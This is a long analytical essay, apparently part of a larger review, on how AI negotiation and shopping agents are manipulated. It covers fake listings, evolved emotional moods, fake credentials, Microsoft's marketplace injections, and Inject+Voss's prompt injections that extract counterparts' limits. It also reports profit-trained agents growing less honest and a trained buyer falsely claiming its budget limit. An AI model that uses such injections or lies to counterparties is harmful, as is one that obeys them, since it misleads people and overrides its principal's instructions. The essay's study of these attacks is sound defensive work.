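An informal test published in Search Engine Journal in November 2026 found something similar in online shopping. It involved no bargaining and was not peer-reviewed, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments above. The tester had nine models buy Christmas presents from sets of ten invented listings. In about half of the 6,156 runs, one listing was an obvious fake, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price no more than a quarter of the other listings' prices.

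The models bought the fake 37% of the time. On 315 occasions a model wrote that a deal looked suspicious, and on 137 of those (43%) it bought the fake anyway, so the models that voiced doubt did no better than average. The comparison is rough because some models don't show their reasoning and may have had doubts that couldn't be counted. Claude Sonnet wrote that the price of one air fryer "could be a trap", then chose that air fryer because nothing else in the listing confirmed the suspicion.

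Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus never bought the fake in 360 attempts, while Claude Haiku bought it 60% of the time. The tester could only guess why they differed.

### Possible explanations

Perhaps the agents lacked an instruction connecting their suspicion to an action. The results for Grok support this, since the same trust scores led to many more deals once agents were told how to use them. However, the guidance also included general advice about counting votes. Agents that received it with random trust scores reached deals in 55.5% of the games with one hard bargainer, ten points more than agents with neither. That difference could be chance, but some of the 23-point gain may have come from the advice alone. Instructions also failed for Gemini's agents, which did not improve, and for Cosentino and colleagues' informed agents, which had been told to treat the other side's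 priorities as leverage and never to give them away for free.

Pressure to finish the task may also help a recognised deceiver succeed. The car negotiators' instructions stressed that making a deal was important and that any deal above the walk-away point was better than none. The walk-away point was the worst contract the rules allowed, so almost any offer qualified. These instructions could explain why sellers gave so much away, but so could a habit of seeking agreement learned in training. However, buyers had the same instructions, and those running on Qwen were much less accommodating.

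Eagerness for a deal can't explain why the hard bargainers rejected good deals alongside a known saboteur. It doesn't fully explain the shopping results either, because a model could have finished its task by buying one of the other nine listings. The wording of the shopping request mattered more. Models bought the fake on 53% of trips when the tester asked for the best value, and on 19% when the tester stated no preference.

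The agents also had ways to pause. The shopping models could ask the tester a question before buying, but in the 315 cases where they voiced doubt, they asked only ten questions, all about the size of some slippers. In the five-party games, an agent could wait through as many as 15 rounds, but the saboteur needed it to wait.

The near misses suggest a simpler fault, in which the agent never works out what its suspicion implies for its decision. Written reasoning seems to affect that decision. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers took reasoning from one decision in a simple grid world and inserted it into another, and the model's action followed the inserted reasoning. A hard bargainer that writes "the aviation board can't be trusted" and stops there has given itself no reason to accept. If it went on to write that the board will reject, that two rejections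 mean no deal, and that its own rejection would be the second, it would have a clear reason to accept.

Researchers could test this by asking each agent, just before it votes, how many rejections it expects and what will happen if it also rejects the deal. A wrong answer would suggest a reasoning failure. If the agent answers correctly and still rejects a deal it would be better off accepting, the problem is how it chooses, and more accurate trust scores would not fix it.

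## Pressure, false authority and disguised instructions

Most of the deceivers described so far changed what an agent believed about a seller's costs, a car's transmission or another party's motives. Manipulation can raise the price an agent pays without changing any such belief. A rice seller who threatens to pack up unless the buyer answers at once has claimed nothing about the rice. The buyer's agent could check the grade and the market price, find no false statement, and still pay $1.90 because the message made a quick agreement seem important.

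Fact-checking doesn't help much, even when the message makes a factual claim. The agent has to work out what would follow if the claim were true. Even if the seller's children depend on this sale, the rice is still worth only $2.00 to the buyer. The principal may want to pay extra out of kindness, but that is the principal's decision. A real deadline matters because it removes the option of waiting, but the buyer can still compare the price with what it would pay elsewhere.

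An agent may defer to a claim of authority, such as an award or a legal limit on prices, instead of checking it. If a message imitates an instruction from the agent's operator, the agent may obey it without being persuaded of anything.

### Moods chosen for their effect on the price

In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a buyer's agent that changes its emotional tone during a negotiation. Before each message, a program gives the buyer's language model a line such as "You feel angry", and the model writes in that mood. The program chooses among seven moods (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral) using a table of probabilities. After an angry message, for example, the table might give a 60% chance of sadness, 30% of a neutral tone and 10% of more anger.

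The program finds a good table by a process that resembles breeding:

1. It creates a set of buyers with random sequences of moods, has each one negotiate, and scores the results.
2. It keeps the best buyers unchanged and picks parents for the rest, favouring high scorers.
3. It cuts two parents' sequences at the same point and joins the pieces. "Angry, angry, sad, neutral" and "happy, neutral, afraid, sad" might produce "angry, angry, afraid, sad".
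4. It occasionally replaces a mood at random. It then updates the table according to how often each mood follows another in the new sequences.

The whole cycle runs five times. A buyer that fails to reach a deal scores zero. Otherwise, leaving out a constant multiplier, the score is:

score = share of possible savings ÷ (1 + log of the number of rounds)

Suppose a seller opens at $2.00 for rice that cost $1.00, and the buyer gets it for $1.60. The buyer saved 40 cents of a possible dollar, or 0.4. With natural logarithms, the buyer scores 0.14 if the deal took six rounds and 0.12 if it took ten. Like a reward based on the share of the surplus, this score doesn't depend on how the buyer got the discount.

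Long and colleagues tested these buyers on 20 cases from a public collection of negotiations over second-hand goods and housing, with prices from $50 to $5,000. Buyers and sellers ran on GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3.1, which gave nine pairings. The sellers had no assigned moods. In all nine pairings, the evolved buyers got bigger discounts than buyers with no assigned mood or one fixed mood.

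In a separate test of how many cycles the evolution needed, buyers got an average of 11.4% off the seller's opening price after one cycle, 35.4% after three and 41.7% after five. Ten cycles brought no further improvement. The test compared earlier and later versions of the evolved buyer, so it doesn't show how much of the discount a buyer with no assigned mood would have got anyway.

The sellers' weaknesses depended on their model. GPT-5-mini conceded to angry and disgusted buyers but not to sad or fearful ones, while DeepSeek was more susceptible to sadness and fear. Gemini hardly reacted to any fixed negative mood but gave bigger discounts to buyers whose moods had evolved. A seller that passes a test against angry buyers may therefore still be vulnerable to sad buyers, or to buyers who alternate between anger and sadness.

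It is less clear that the sellers were reacting to emotion, because a model told that it feels angry may also bid lower, and opening offers alone can move prices a long way. Researchers could separate the effect of emotion from that of the bids by sending the seller the same series of bids in angry and neutral wording. The evolved buyers also faced the same sellers they had practised on, so they might do worse against unfamiliar ones.

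Some sellers also used pressure. One threatened to raise the price unless the buyer committed within five rounds, and others made false claims about a product's condition or the demand for it. Long and colleagues attribute these tactics to the evolutionary process, but that process changed only the buyers. The sellers' models probably produced these tactics without special training.

### Fake awards and invented scares

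*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested false authority in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Customers' agents searched for Mexican restaurants or building contractors, asked them questions, received offers and paid. Each agent had to find the business that offered every item and amenity its customer wanted at the lowest price, such as crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music.

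The researchers then added manipulative text to some businesses' descriptions, which customers' agents read when they searched. They tried five tactics:

- Authority: fake credentials, such as a mention in the Michelin Guide.
- Social proof: invented reviews and a claim of more than 50,000 satisfied customers.
- Loss aversion: warnings of food poisoning at nearby restaurants.
- Basic prompt injection: text imitating a system instruction to choose this business every time.
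- Strong prompt injection: a fake emergency notice claiming that the authorities had closed or were investigating its competitors.

The results varied greatly with the model that ran the customer's agent:

| Customer's model | Effect of fake credentials and popularity | Effect of prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none | Almost none |
| GPT-4.1 | Little | Little |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little | Some, from the strong version |
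| GPT-4o | More payments to the manipulator | Often took every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20B | More payments to the manipulator | Often took every payment |
| Qwen3-4B | More payments to the manipulator | Often took every payment |

Bansal and colleagues counted how many payments each business received, out of a maximum of three. When Gemini's agents faced the strong injection in the restaurant market, the average for honest restaurants appears to have dropped to 1.6. A seventh model, Qwen3-14B, sent little money to manipulators, but only because it seldom managed to pay anyone.

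The accompanying blog post, Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), differs from the paper on which models were vulnerable. According to its text, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack, and according to a caption, GPT-4.1 was much more vulnerable than Gemini. The chart's written description lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o instead, so the text and caption probably misname the models.

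A diverted payment isn't necessarily a loss for the customer. Bansal and colleagues valued an order that met every requirement at twice its average price, and any other order at zero. Suppose the flautas cost $11 on average, so the right meal is worth $22. A customer who pays $11 at a restaurant that meets every requirement gains $11. If a fake award leads the agent to pay $11 at a restaurant without live music, the customer loses $11. But if the restaurant with the fake award meets every requirement at the same price, the customer is no worse off, although an honest competitor has lost a sale. The payment counts therefore show which models a manipulator could steer, but not how much their principals lost as a result.

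All the models, including those that ignored fake awards, tended to accept the first offer they received. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 93% of the time in one set of results, and GPT-4o did so every time. The lowest rate was 60%, for GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors. The published percentages are consistent with only about 15 choices per model in each market, but the preference is too strong to be chance. A business can exploit this without lying or applying pressure, just by replying before its competitors. The customer's agent may then never consider a cheaper offer that arrives a moment later.

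### Reasons too strange to have a stock answer

Bansal and colleagues wrote their manipulative messages by hand, using tactics that people already know. Huang, Payne and colleagues had a language model invent stranger ones for *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a follow-up published in May 2026. They gave the model 2,500 Wikipedia articles and asked for about 12 bargaining tactics based on each, roughly 30,000 in total. In one tactic, based on an article about the mathematics of neural networks, the buyer claimed that its payment software could not go above $3. Another cited a "Geneva Coffee Convention" that supposedly capped the price of a coffee bean at $2.

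The researchers tried these tactics in a much simpler market, where one buyer and one seller had five turns to agree. The seller had ten coffee beans, each worth $4 to it. The buyer had $30 and valued each bean at $8. Any price between $4 and $8 would benefit both. At $6, the buyer could afford five beans, and each side would gain $10. At $3, the buyer could afford all ten, but the seller would receive $30 for beans worth $40 to it.

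Huang and colleagues called a seller vulnerable when it sold at a loss, which meant agreeing to a price below $4. In 1,000 negotiations between two copies of GPT-5 with no special tactics, no seller did this. They then gave the GPT-5 buyer the invented tactics and tried three models as sellers. Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 0.2% of negotiations, GPT-5 in 0.5% and Qwen3-4B, a small model, in 17.1%.

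Manipulation may not explain all of Qwen's bad deals. Huang and colleagues report no negotiations between Qwen and an ordinary buyer, and Liang and Xu found that weak models can agree to losing contracts without being tricked. The results for GPT-5 are more informative because it made no losing deals until the buyer used the invented tactics.

The rates may also miss much of the harm, because they count a seller as vulnerable only if it accepts a price below its limit of $4 a bean. In one of the printed tactics, the buyer compares the passing rounds to a rising sea and offers $5 a bean as a "rescue boat". A seller that accepts when it might have got $7 gives up $2 a bean but isn't counted. A program that refused any price below $4 would have prevented every counted loss, but not this one.

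Huang and colleagues suggest that strange reasons work because models have not learned a response to them. When buyers used familiar tactics, such as a low opening offer or an appeal to authority, sellers often identified the tactic in their private reasoning and kept to their price. A model's training data probably includes thousands of warnings about lowball offers and none about a Geneva Coffee Convention, so the model may try to be helpful and work within the supposed limit. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers give no loss rate for familiar tactics in the same market, so it is hard to tell how much the strangeness added to the losses.

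A seller's agent can resist a trick it hasn't seen before. Even if the buyer's payment software really can't go above $3, the seller loses a dollar on every bean it sells at that price, so the agent should refuse, just as it would refuse a buyer who had no more money.

### Messages that pose as instructions

A language model receives both its principal's instructions and its counterparty's messages as text, usually labeled by source, and it is trained to follow instructions. In a prompt injection, a counterparty exploits this by writing a message that the model mistakes for an instruction it should obey. The attack can work without changing the model's estimate of any price, and the model may not even treat the message as part of the negotiation.

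The competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran in February 2025 shows how valuable this can be to the attacker. The results appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2026. In over 180,000 negotiations, agents bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a rental contract or a job offer. Inject+Voss, the agent that imitated system instructions, used them to learn its counterparts' limits. Whenever a counterpart then offered Inject+Voss worse terms than the limit it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to manage that.

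In an earlier version of the paper, based on about 120,000 of the negotiations, Inject+Voss claimed the most value for itself. If a rice seller asks for $1.80 but has privately decided to accept as low as $1.20, a buyer who knows only the market price might settle at $1.50. A buyer who has extracted the seller's limit can keep refusing until the price is close to $1.20. The informed agents in the grocery trials had the same kind of knowledge and still conceded too much, but Inject+Voss had explicit instructions for using that knowledge.

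After each negotiation, agents rated how satisfied they were, and the ratings from Inject+Voss's counterparts placed it in the bottom 4%. Their dissatisfaction didn't protect them, because they had already revealed their limits. The competition's overall ranking also counted satisfaction, which kept Inject+Voss from winning.

The winner, NegoMate, had instructions that guarded against these attacks, with safeguards to keep counterparts from extracting its private analysis. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and still ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed. It also ranked in the 97th percentile for counterparts' satisfaction, which shows that an agent could guard its plans and be pleasant to negotiate with. The safeguards don't fully explain these results, because NegoMate also prepared more thoroughly than most agents.

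People would probably see through most of these messages. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that AI negotiators "can be exploited in ways humans cannot be exploited". Newer models may also be harder to exploit. The competition used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o. In Microsoft's market, injections easily steered GPT-4o but hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two experiments used different attacks, though, and an agent that ignores an order to buy from one restaurant might still answer a well-disguised request for its reservation price.

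The danger also grows when agents talk to many others. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier Microsoft test in which a single malicious message spread through more than 100 connected agents and kept circulating for over twelve minutes. Even GPT-5 struggled in that setting. A purchasing agent that shares suppliers' messages with its principal's other agents could spread an attack that began in one negotiation.

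### Whether friendliness gets past an agent's guard

One competitor told its agent, named The Art of the Deal, to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away from it, and it struggled to claim value because so many of its negotiations ended without a deal. Another agent, Therapist 2.0, had instructions to act as a therapist, build rapport above all else, and use everything it learned by listening to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It succeeded, and its counterparts were pleased with it.

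These two agents fit a broader pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate each agent's instructions for warmth and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and a focus on self-interest. Warm agents reached deals significantly more often in every kind of negotiation. When they reached a deal, they claimed less of the value than colder agents, while dominant agents claimed more. In the rental and job negotiations, warm agents still earned more overall because their extra deals more than made up for their smaller share.

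For example, suppose a warm rice seller closes nine deals in ten and gets 45 cents of the one-dollar surplus each time. A ruthless seller gets 60 cents but closes only six in ten. The warm seller averages 40.5 cents per negotiation and the ruthless one 36 cents. If the ruthless seller closed seven in ten, it would average 42 cents and come out ahead. Ruthlessness therefore pays when counterparties have little choice but to stay. Curhan makes a similar point to Walsh, saying that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives.

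The results suggest, but don't establish, that agents reject a hostile tone more readily than friendly exploitation. The ruthless agent presumably made harsher demands as well as ruder ones, so its counterparts may have left because of the prices. Sending the same offers in both a friendly and a hostile tone would show whether tone was the reason. The test would also need to include unfair offers, to check whether agents wrongly give tone more weight than price.

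Long and colleagues found that angry buyers often got better prices than buyers with no assigned mood, but negotiations broke down more often with buyers in negative moods than with those in positive ones. Hostility may therefore win concessions from some agents and drive others away, so whether a ruthless opponent comes out ahead may depend on how many leave.

Friendly exploitation is harder to notice because the victim's agent reports a good experience. A company that rated suppliers by how pleasant its agents found them would have given Therapist 2.0 high marks. Vaccaro and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between agents' satisfaction and people's, so researchers can learn something about one from the other. But satisfied people can overpay too, so a principal needs to compare the price with its alternatives rather than rely on the agent's impression of the seller.

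### Free snacks and other real losses

Nobody lost money in Microsoft's markets, the haggling that Long and colleagues simulated, or the MIT competition. Their results show how agents respond to manipulation under particular rules, but GPT-5's loss rate of one in 200 is not an estimate of how often a real company's agent would sell at a loss. Every buyer in those trials was trying to manipulate the seller, whereas most real customers just want to buy something. However, a manipulator who finds a message that works can send it thousands of times.

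Huang and colleagues describe a case, reported by *The Wall Street Journal*, in which the newspaper's journalists dealt with an AI agent that sold real goods from a vending machine. They persuaded it that they needed a PlayStation "for marketing purposes", asked for free snacks for a company event, and showed it fake official documents. The agent gave away snacks and agreed to deals at a loss.

Huang and colleagues believe that a human seller would have dismissed these requests. They are probably right about the PlayStation, but forged documents do deceive people, and nobody tried the same requests on a human shopkeeper. The account is useful evidence that the tactics can work outside a simulation, but it gives no total for the losses, so it is little help in estimating what the tactics would cost a business.

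Checking the journalists' stories would have given the agent only limited protection. It might have discovered that the documents were forged, but the company event could easily have been real. Even then, a shop has no reason to supply the snacks for free unless its owner has agreed.

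## What training for helpfulness and training for profit each teach

An agent that gives free snacks to anyone with a convincing story may be doing what its model learned in training. After a language model learns to continue text, its developer usually trains it further to be a helpful assistant. In the best-known method, people compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the model more likely to write the kind they prefer. People mostly prefer answers that give them what they asked for. In a chat, the model serves the person asking, but in a negotiation the messages come from a counterparty whose requests the agent often has to refuse.

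A developer can also train an agent on practice negotiations and score it by how much money it makes. This corrects some of an assistant's habits, but the score doesn't indicate whether anyone lied to the agent.

### An assistant at the bargaining table

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The buyer's and seller's agents both knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The researchers varied the buyer's budget from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. They told the buyer's agent to pay as little as possible and not to reveal its budget unless necessary.

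Many buyers' agents revealed their budget as soon as the seller asked. Suppose a speaker retails for $100 and the buyer's budget is $120. The seller asks how much the buyer can spend, hears "$120", and asks for $115. The buyer has the retail price too, but accepts because $115 is within its budget. The seller gets $15 more than retail without lying. When budgets were above the retail price, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen models sometimes paid more than retail. The stronger models, including o3, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, did not.

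Buyers with larger budgets also got smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. Once the seller's price fell below their budget, buyers tended to accept it instead of pushing for less. Some of the gap probably exists because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only buy at a discount. But if the rest comes from the agent's habits, a principal might save money by understating its budget to its own agent.

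Zhu and colleagues blame unstable decisions and poor instruction-following for these buyers' behavior, which looks like too much eagerness to please. Some of their evidence supports that explanation. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the small models, agreed to prices above its budget about 12% of the time, but it was also the most likely to keep haggling after the seller had named a final price, until the 30 rounds ran out. If eagerness to please were the only cause, it would have accepted the price or politely left.

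*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) describes a stranger failure, in which an agent slips into its counterparty's role. Agents acting for customers booked hotel rooms, bought cars or ordered industrial supplies from agents acting for sellers. GPT-4o then judged whether either agent had begun to talk or decide like the other. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 91% of 150 conversations, although other models used as judges found such slips more often.

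In one booking, a hotel's agent offered a room for $160. The customer's agent replied that it had saved the offer "for you" and asked whether it could help with anything else. The hotel confirmed the booking at $160, although the instructions the paper prints for such a customer set a budget of $150.

The frequency of these slips depended heavily on the model. Customers' agents running on GPT-5 slipped in 2% to 10% of completed conversations, depending on what they were buying, and those running on Gemini 2.5 Flash slipped in 64% to 73%. Models that reasoned before answering did only a little better, slipping 32.8% of the time on average, compared with 37.7% for models that didn't, and more reasoning brought no further improvement. Slips usually began after about seven turns.

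Customers' agents slipped much more often than sellers' agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data may contain more examples of the business's side of a conversation. An assistant's stock phrases also sound like a hotel receptionist's, so a model that has produced them thousands of times in training may return to them in a long conversation. But two Llama 3.1 models, which presumably had assistant training as well, slipped only 9% to 12% of the time. If this training is the cause, its details must matter a lot.

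An agent that confuses its role doesn't always cost its customer money. A car dealer's agent asked for $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera. The buyer's agent, talking as if it were the seller, offered to "include the backup camera" and keep the total at $35,000. The dealer's agent agreed, which saved the buyer $1,000.

An agent that speaks for the hotel might also be easier to deceive, because it has little reason to question what the hotel says. The experiment did not test this with false claims. When the researchers made each agent state its role alongside every message, the GPT and Claude models slipped into speaking for the hotel only about 9% of the time. This suggests the agents had lost track of whom they represented and were not trying to help the hotel.

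Neither experiment isolates the effect of assistant training. To do that, researchers would have to test the same model in the same negotiations before and after the training.

### A score that counts only the price

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, an assistant that had several of these weaknesses. In one negotiation, it had $56 to spend on a cologne listed at $70. It opened at $50, which left it little room. When the seller asked for $60, it offered $56 and called this "my max budget". The seller, whose cost was $23.24, accepted at once. Besides being too eager, the buyer misjudged its limit, describing $60 in its private notes as within its $56 budget.

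The researchers then trained this model as a buyer. The seller was a second copy of the same model, which stayed unchanged and which the software prevented from selling below cost. After each negotiation that ended in a deal, a program calculated the buyer's score:

score = (budget − price) ÷ |budget − cost|

The vertical bars denote absolute value, which matters only when the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget. Any deal then scores below zero, and the buyer does best to walk away, because a negotiation without a deal scores zero. A buyer that offers more than its budget, or writes its answer in the wrong format, scores −1.

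Suppose the budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $30, so there are $20 to divide. A price of $35 saves the buyer $15 and scores 0.75. A price of $45 saves $5 and scores 0.25. The same score can result from very different negotiations:

| What happened | Price | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An honest seller refused to go lower | $45 | 0.25 |
| The seller falsely claimed that its cost was $44 | $45 | 0.25 |
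| The buyer pointed out cheaper offers elsewhere | $35 | 0.75 |
| The buyer falsely claimed that $35 was its limit | $35 | 0.75 |
| The seller hid a fault that made the goods worthless | $35 | 0.75 |
| The buyer suspected the fault and left | No deal | 0 |

A lie about cost lowers the buyer's score if it raises the price, so the training discourages a buyer from believing such lies, but it discourages giving in to an honest but stubborn seller just as much. A hidden fault has no effect on the score, because the formula treats the budget as what the goods are worth. The buyer in the fifth row has lost $35 and scores 0.75, while the one that sensibly left scores zero. Training on many cases like these would teach an agent to ignore signs of a fault.

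Liu and colleagues used products from Amazon listings and gave none of them hidden faults, so the omission did no harm in their experiment. The omission would matter in a market like the one in the used-car trials, where sellers concealed a failing transmission. A developer could correct the formula for training by replacing the budget with the goods' true value to the buyer, which a simulation can reveal after the deal. In a real purchase, that value may not be known for months.

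### Four phases of learning

Each training step used 64 products, and the buyer negotiated for each one eight times. The program compared the eight scores for each product, and training made the buyer more likely to repeat what it had done in the better negotiations. If the scores average 0.40 and one is 0.75, the buyer becomes more likely to repeat everything it wrote in the 0.75 negotiation, even if the higher score came only from ignoring a lie, telling one or opening with a lower bid.

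Over 60 steps, the buyer's behaviour went through four phases:

1. In the first 12 steps, it learned to open with much lower bids, and its share of the surplus rose.
2. By about step 20, its bids were so low that sellers often refused to deal. The conversations got longer, more of them failed, and the average score stopped rising.
3. From step 20 to step 30, it opened slightly higher and reached more deals.
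4. From step 30 on, it lowered its opening bids again, but this time about 90% of the negotiations still ended in a deal.

Liu and colleagues attribute the fourth phase to better persuasion. That is possible, but the buyer practised against a single unchanging seller model, so it may also have learned which series of bids that model accepts, regardless of what the buyer says.

The trained buyer's average score on new products was 0.77, compared with 0.01 before training. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning, the best of the models without this training, scored 0.40. The researchers also tested the buyers against sellers with instructions to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse almost everything, and against a seller running on GPT-5.4. All the other sellers ran on Qwen3-30B. The paper's appendix gives these results:

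| Seller | Trained buyer's score | GPT-5.4 buyer's score | Trained buyer's deals | GPT-5.4 buyer's deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.40 | 92% | 92% |
| Begging | 0.70 | 0.38 | 77% | 89% |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 0.23 | 73% | 64% |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | 0.03 | 40% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 75% | 91% |

Some of these figures are hard to reconcile with others in the paper. The main text gives GPT-5.4 lower scores against the insulting and unyielding sellers, 0.13 and roughly zero. A buyer's average score should also roughly equal its share of the surplus in completed deals times the proportion of negotiations that end in a deal. It does against the ordinary seller (0.84 × 0.92 = 0.77), but against the GPT-5.4 seller the paper reports 0.408 for both the score and the share, even though a quarter of the negotiations failed.

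The 0.408 figure is more likely to be the buyer's score than its share of the surplus in completed deals, because most other rows in the same table make sense if the "share" column counts failed negotiations as zero. In that case, the buyer took about 54% of the surplus when it made a deal. If 0.408 is instead the share in completed deals, the score should be only about 0.31. The results for the begging seller are ambiguous in the same way, and the less favourable reading would cut the trained buyer's score from 0.70 to about 0.54. The trained buyer beats GPT-5.4 against both sellers on either reading.

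### Holding firm without judging what is true

The three difficult sellers differed from the ordinary one in tone and stubbornness. They were instructed to plead, threaten or refuse, but not to make false claims. A buyer can do well against all three by bidding low and raising its bids slowly, as it would with the ordinary seller. It doesn't need to find out whether a begging seller is desperate, because the score is the same either way. The results therefore show that the trained buyer can hold firm under pressure, but not that it can recognise a lie.

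Resistance to begging explains little of the trained buyer's lead. GPT-5.4's score barely fell, from 0.40 against the ordinary seller to 0.38 against the begging one, while the trained buyer's fell from 0.77 to 0.70 and it lost more deals. GPT-5.4 was already far behind with the ordinary seller, although Liu and colleagues attribute the other models' low scores against the begging seller to "artificial empathy", a tendency to give way out of apparent sympathy. Insults had a larger effect on GPT-5.4 than begging did, though the insulting seller may also have made worse offers.

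The trained buyer's second attempt at the cologne shows that a high score can hide a successful lie. The buyer opened at $10 and said it was "really tight on budget". The seller replied that it couldn't go below $30, which was false, since its cost was $23.24. The buyer then bid $25, noting privately that this would test the seller's flexibility. The seller refused and asked for $35. The buyer offered $30 and said, "I can go no higher", although it had $56, and the seller accepted.

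The buyer had some doubt about the $30 minimum, since it bid less than that, but it ended up paying exactly $30. It scored 0.79 and would have scored about 0.95 at $25. The false minimum may have cost it $5, though the seller might have refused $25 even without naming a minimum. Either way, the training program recorded an excellent result, so the score did not discourage what the buyer did, including its lie about its own limit.

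To test whether an agent recognises lies, researchers would need sellers whose claims the agent could check against what it already knew. Half the sellers might claim a cost that fits the market price and their earlier offers, and the other half a cost that contradicts them. An agent with good judgement would discount the contradictory claims more, while one that had only learned to haggle would treat both kinds alike.

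### Stronger bargainers, less honest messages

Miceli-Barone and colleagues followed their grocery trials with a training experiment that used the same bargaining rules. They chose a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and switched off its reasoning to save computing time. They trained only the buyer in some runs, only the seller in others, and used self-play in a third set, with copies of one agent taking both sides. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus.

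The researchers used two learning methods, GRPO and CISPO, which differ mainly in how they limit each example's influence on the model. The model attempted each negotiation 16 times, and the researchers trained it on the ranking of the scores instead of the scores themselves, so that one extreme score couldn't dominate the training.

When they trained only one side, that agent knew its counterparty's true limit. The untrained models in the grocery trials had wasted this knowledge and done worse for having it. After training, Qwen3-8B used it well:

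| Agent and method | Change in price, as a share of the surplus | Change in that agent's honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

When a buyer and seller have a dollar to divide over a bag of rice, the trained buyer pays about 45 cents less than the untrained one. The honesty scores use the 0-to-4 scale from the grocery trials, so a fall of 0.72 is substantial. When neither side knew the other's limit, the CISPO seller's honesty fell further, by 0.85.

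The CISPO seller pushed its average price slightly above the buyer's limit, so an untrained buyer that had been getting 63% of the surplus was now losing about 3% on average. The buyer knew its own limit, so it could make this mistake without being deceived. The share of negotiations ending in a deal also fell by 28 percentage points because of the seller's demands.

Misleading messages became more common as these agents learned to get better prices, although nobody rewarded them for lying. That doesn't prove the lies produced the better prices. In one published example, two agents trained through self-play settled on $6.50 for a large bag of salt, even though the buyer would pay at most $6.17. Training had changed their offers far more than their wording. Their first messages were polite remarks about finding a fair price, almost the same as those of the untrained model.

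The judge gave the seller in that example 0 for honesty, although the seller's printed message made no claim about its cost. The seller may have lied in the next round, or the judge may have treated an aggressive price as dishonest. The untrained agents' scores provide a rough check on the judge. When the researchers trained only the buyer, the unchanged seller's honesty score still fell by about 0.1 in some conditions. The judge's scores therefore depend partly on the counterparty's behaviour, but that effect is too small to explain a fall of 0.72.

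### More trusting words and lower prices

Buyers trained for profit became slightly more credulous when neither side knew the other's limit, although such training might be expected to make them more suspicious. Their credulity score rose by 0.11 with GRPO and by 0.12 with CISPO, and the rise appeared in about ten separate training runs. In the same condition, the buyers paid less than before, by 12% to 21% of the surplus.

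The buyer's training helps explain this. Its instructions always included the seller's true limit, so it never had to assess whether the seller's claims about that limit were true. If a seller with a limit of $1.20 said, "I can't take less than $1.70," the buyer could answer pleasantly and bid $1.25. Challenging the claim would have earned it nothing unless the challenge moved the price. A habit of pleasant agreement would look like credulity to a judge who reads the messages.

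The buyer's credulity score did not rise in every condition. When the seller knew the buyer's limit but the buyer didn't know the seller's, the score stayed about the same with GRPO and fell by 0.10 with CISPO. Trained sellers' credulity scores fell by 0.26 to 0.65, although they too had known the other side's limit throughout training. They probably hadn't learned to judge claims any better than the buyers had, and a seller that simply demands more can appear more sceptical on the judge's scale.

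The credulity scores are harder to interpret because they also vary with the counterparty. When an untrained buyer faced the GRPO seller, the buyer's credulity score rose by 0.46, four times the rise from training the buyer itself. The buyer was the same model as before, so it hadn't become more trusting by nature. It may have given in more because the seller was more forceful or more misleading.

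### Two copies that both hold out

In self-play, each time one role improves, the other faces a harder opponent. This can produce very strong players in games such as chess, where one side must lose for the other to win. But in bargaining, both sides lose when they fail to agree. Suppose a buyer and a seller usually split a dollar evenly. Either can earn more by holding out for 60 cents if the other gives way, but if both learn to hold out, they get nothing.

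In the trials, two copies of the self-play agent made fewer deals with each other than two copies of the untrained model did, and their deals mostly favoured the seller. After training with CISPO, the two sides together captured 83% of the available surplus when only the buyer knew both limits, down from 90% before training. The paper's main text reports that the largest loss from self-play was 14% of the surplus. According to the appendix, that figure comes from a test in which a seller from the self-play runs faced an untrained buyer, and the loss for two trained copies in the same condition was about 8%.

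Self-play could still have taught suspicion, since the copies sometimes didn't know each other's limits and sometimes misled each other. When neither side knew the other's limit, the sellers' honesty scores fell by 0.24 to 0.43. Yet the credulity scores of the buyers who trained against them rose slightly, by about 0.15, and this time the buyers paid more.

### When suspicion pays

An agent learns suspicion from a reward only if its training partners deceive it and being deceived lowers its score. In the earlier example of the seller who says, "My cost is high," the buyer's best response depended on how many low-cost sellers lie. Profit training would therefore teach a buyer to believe the claim if few low-cost sellers in its training market lie, and to doubt it if they all do.

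Each agent would have learned a fixed response to a sentence, based on how common lies were in its training, without learning to tell an honest seller from a dishonest one. Each would lose money by using that response in the other agent's market.

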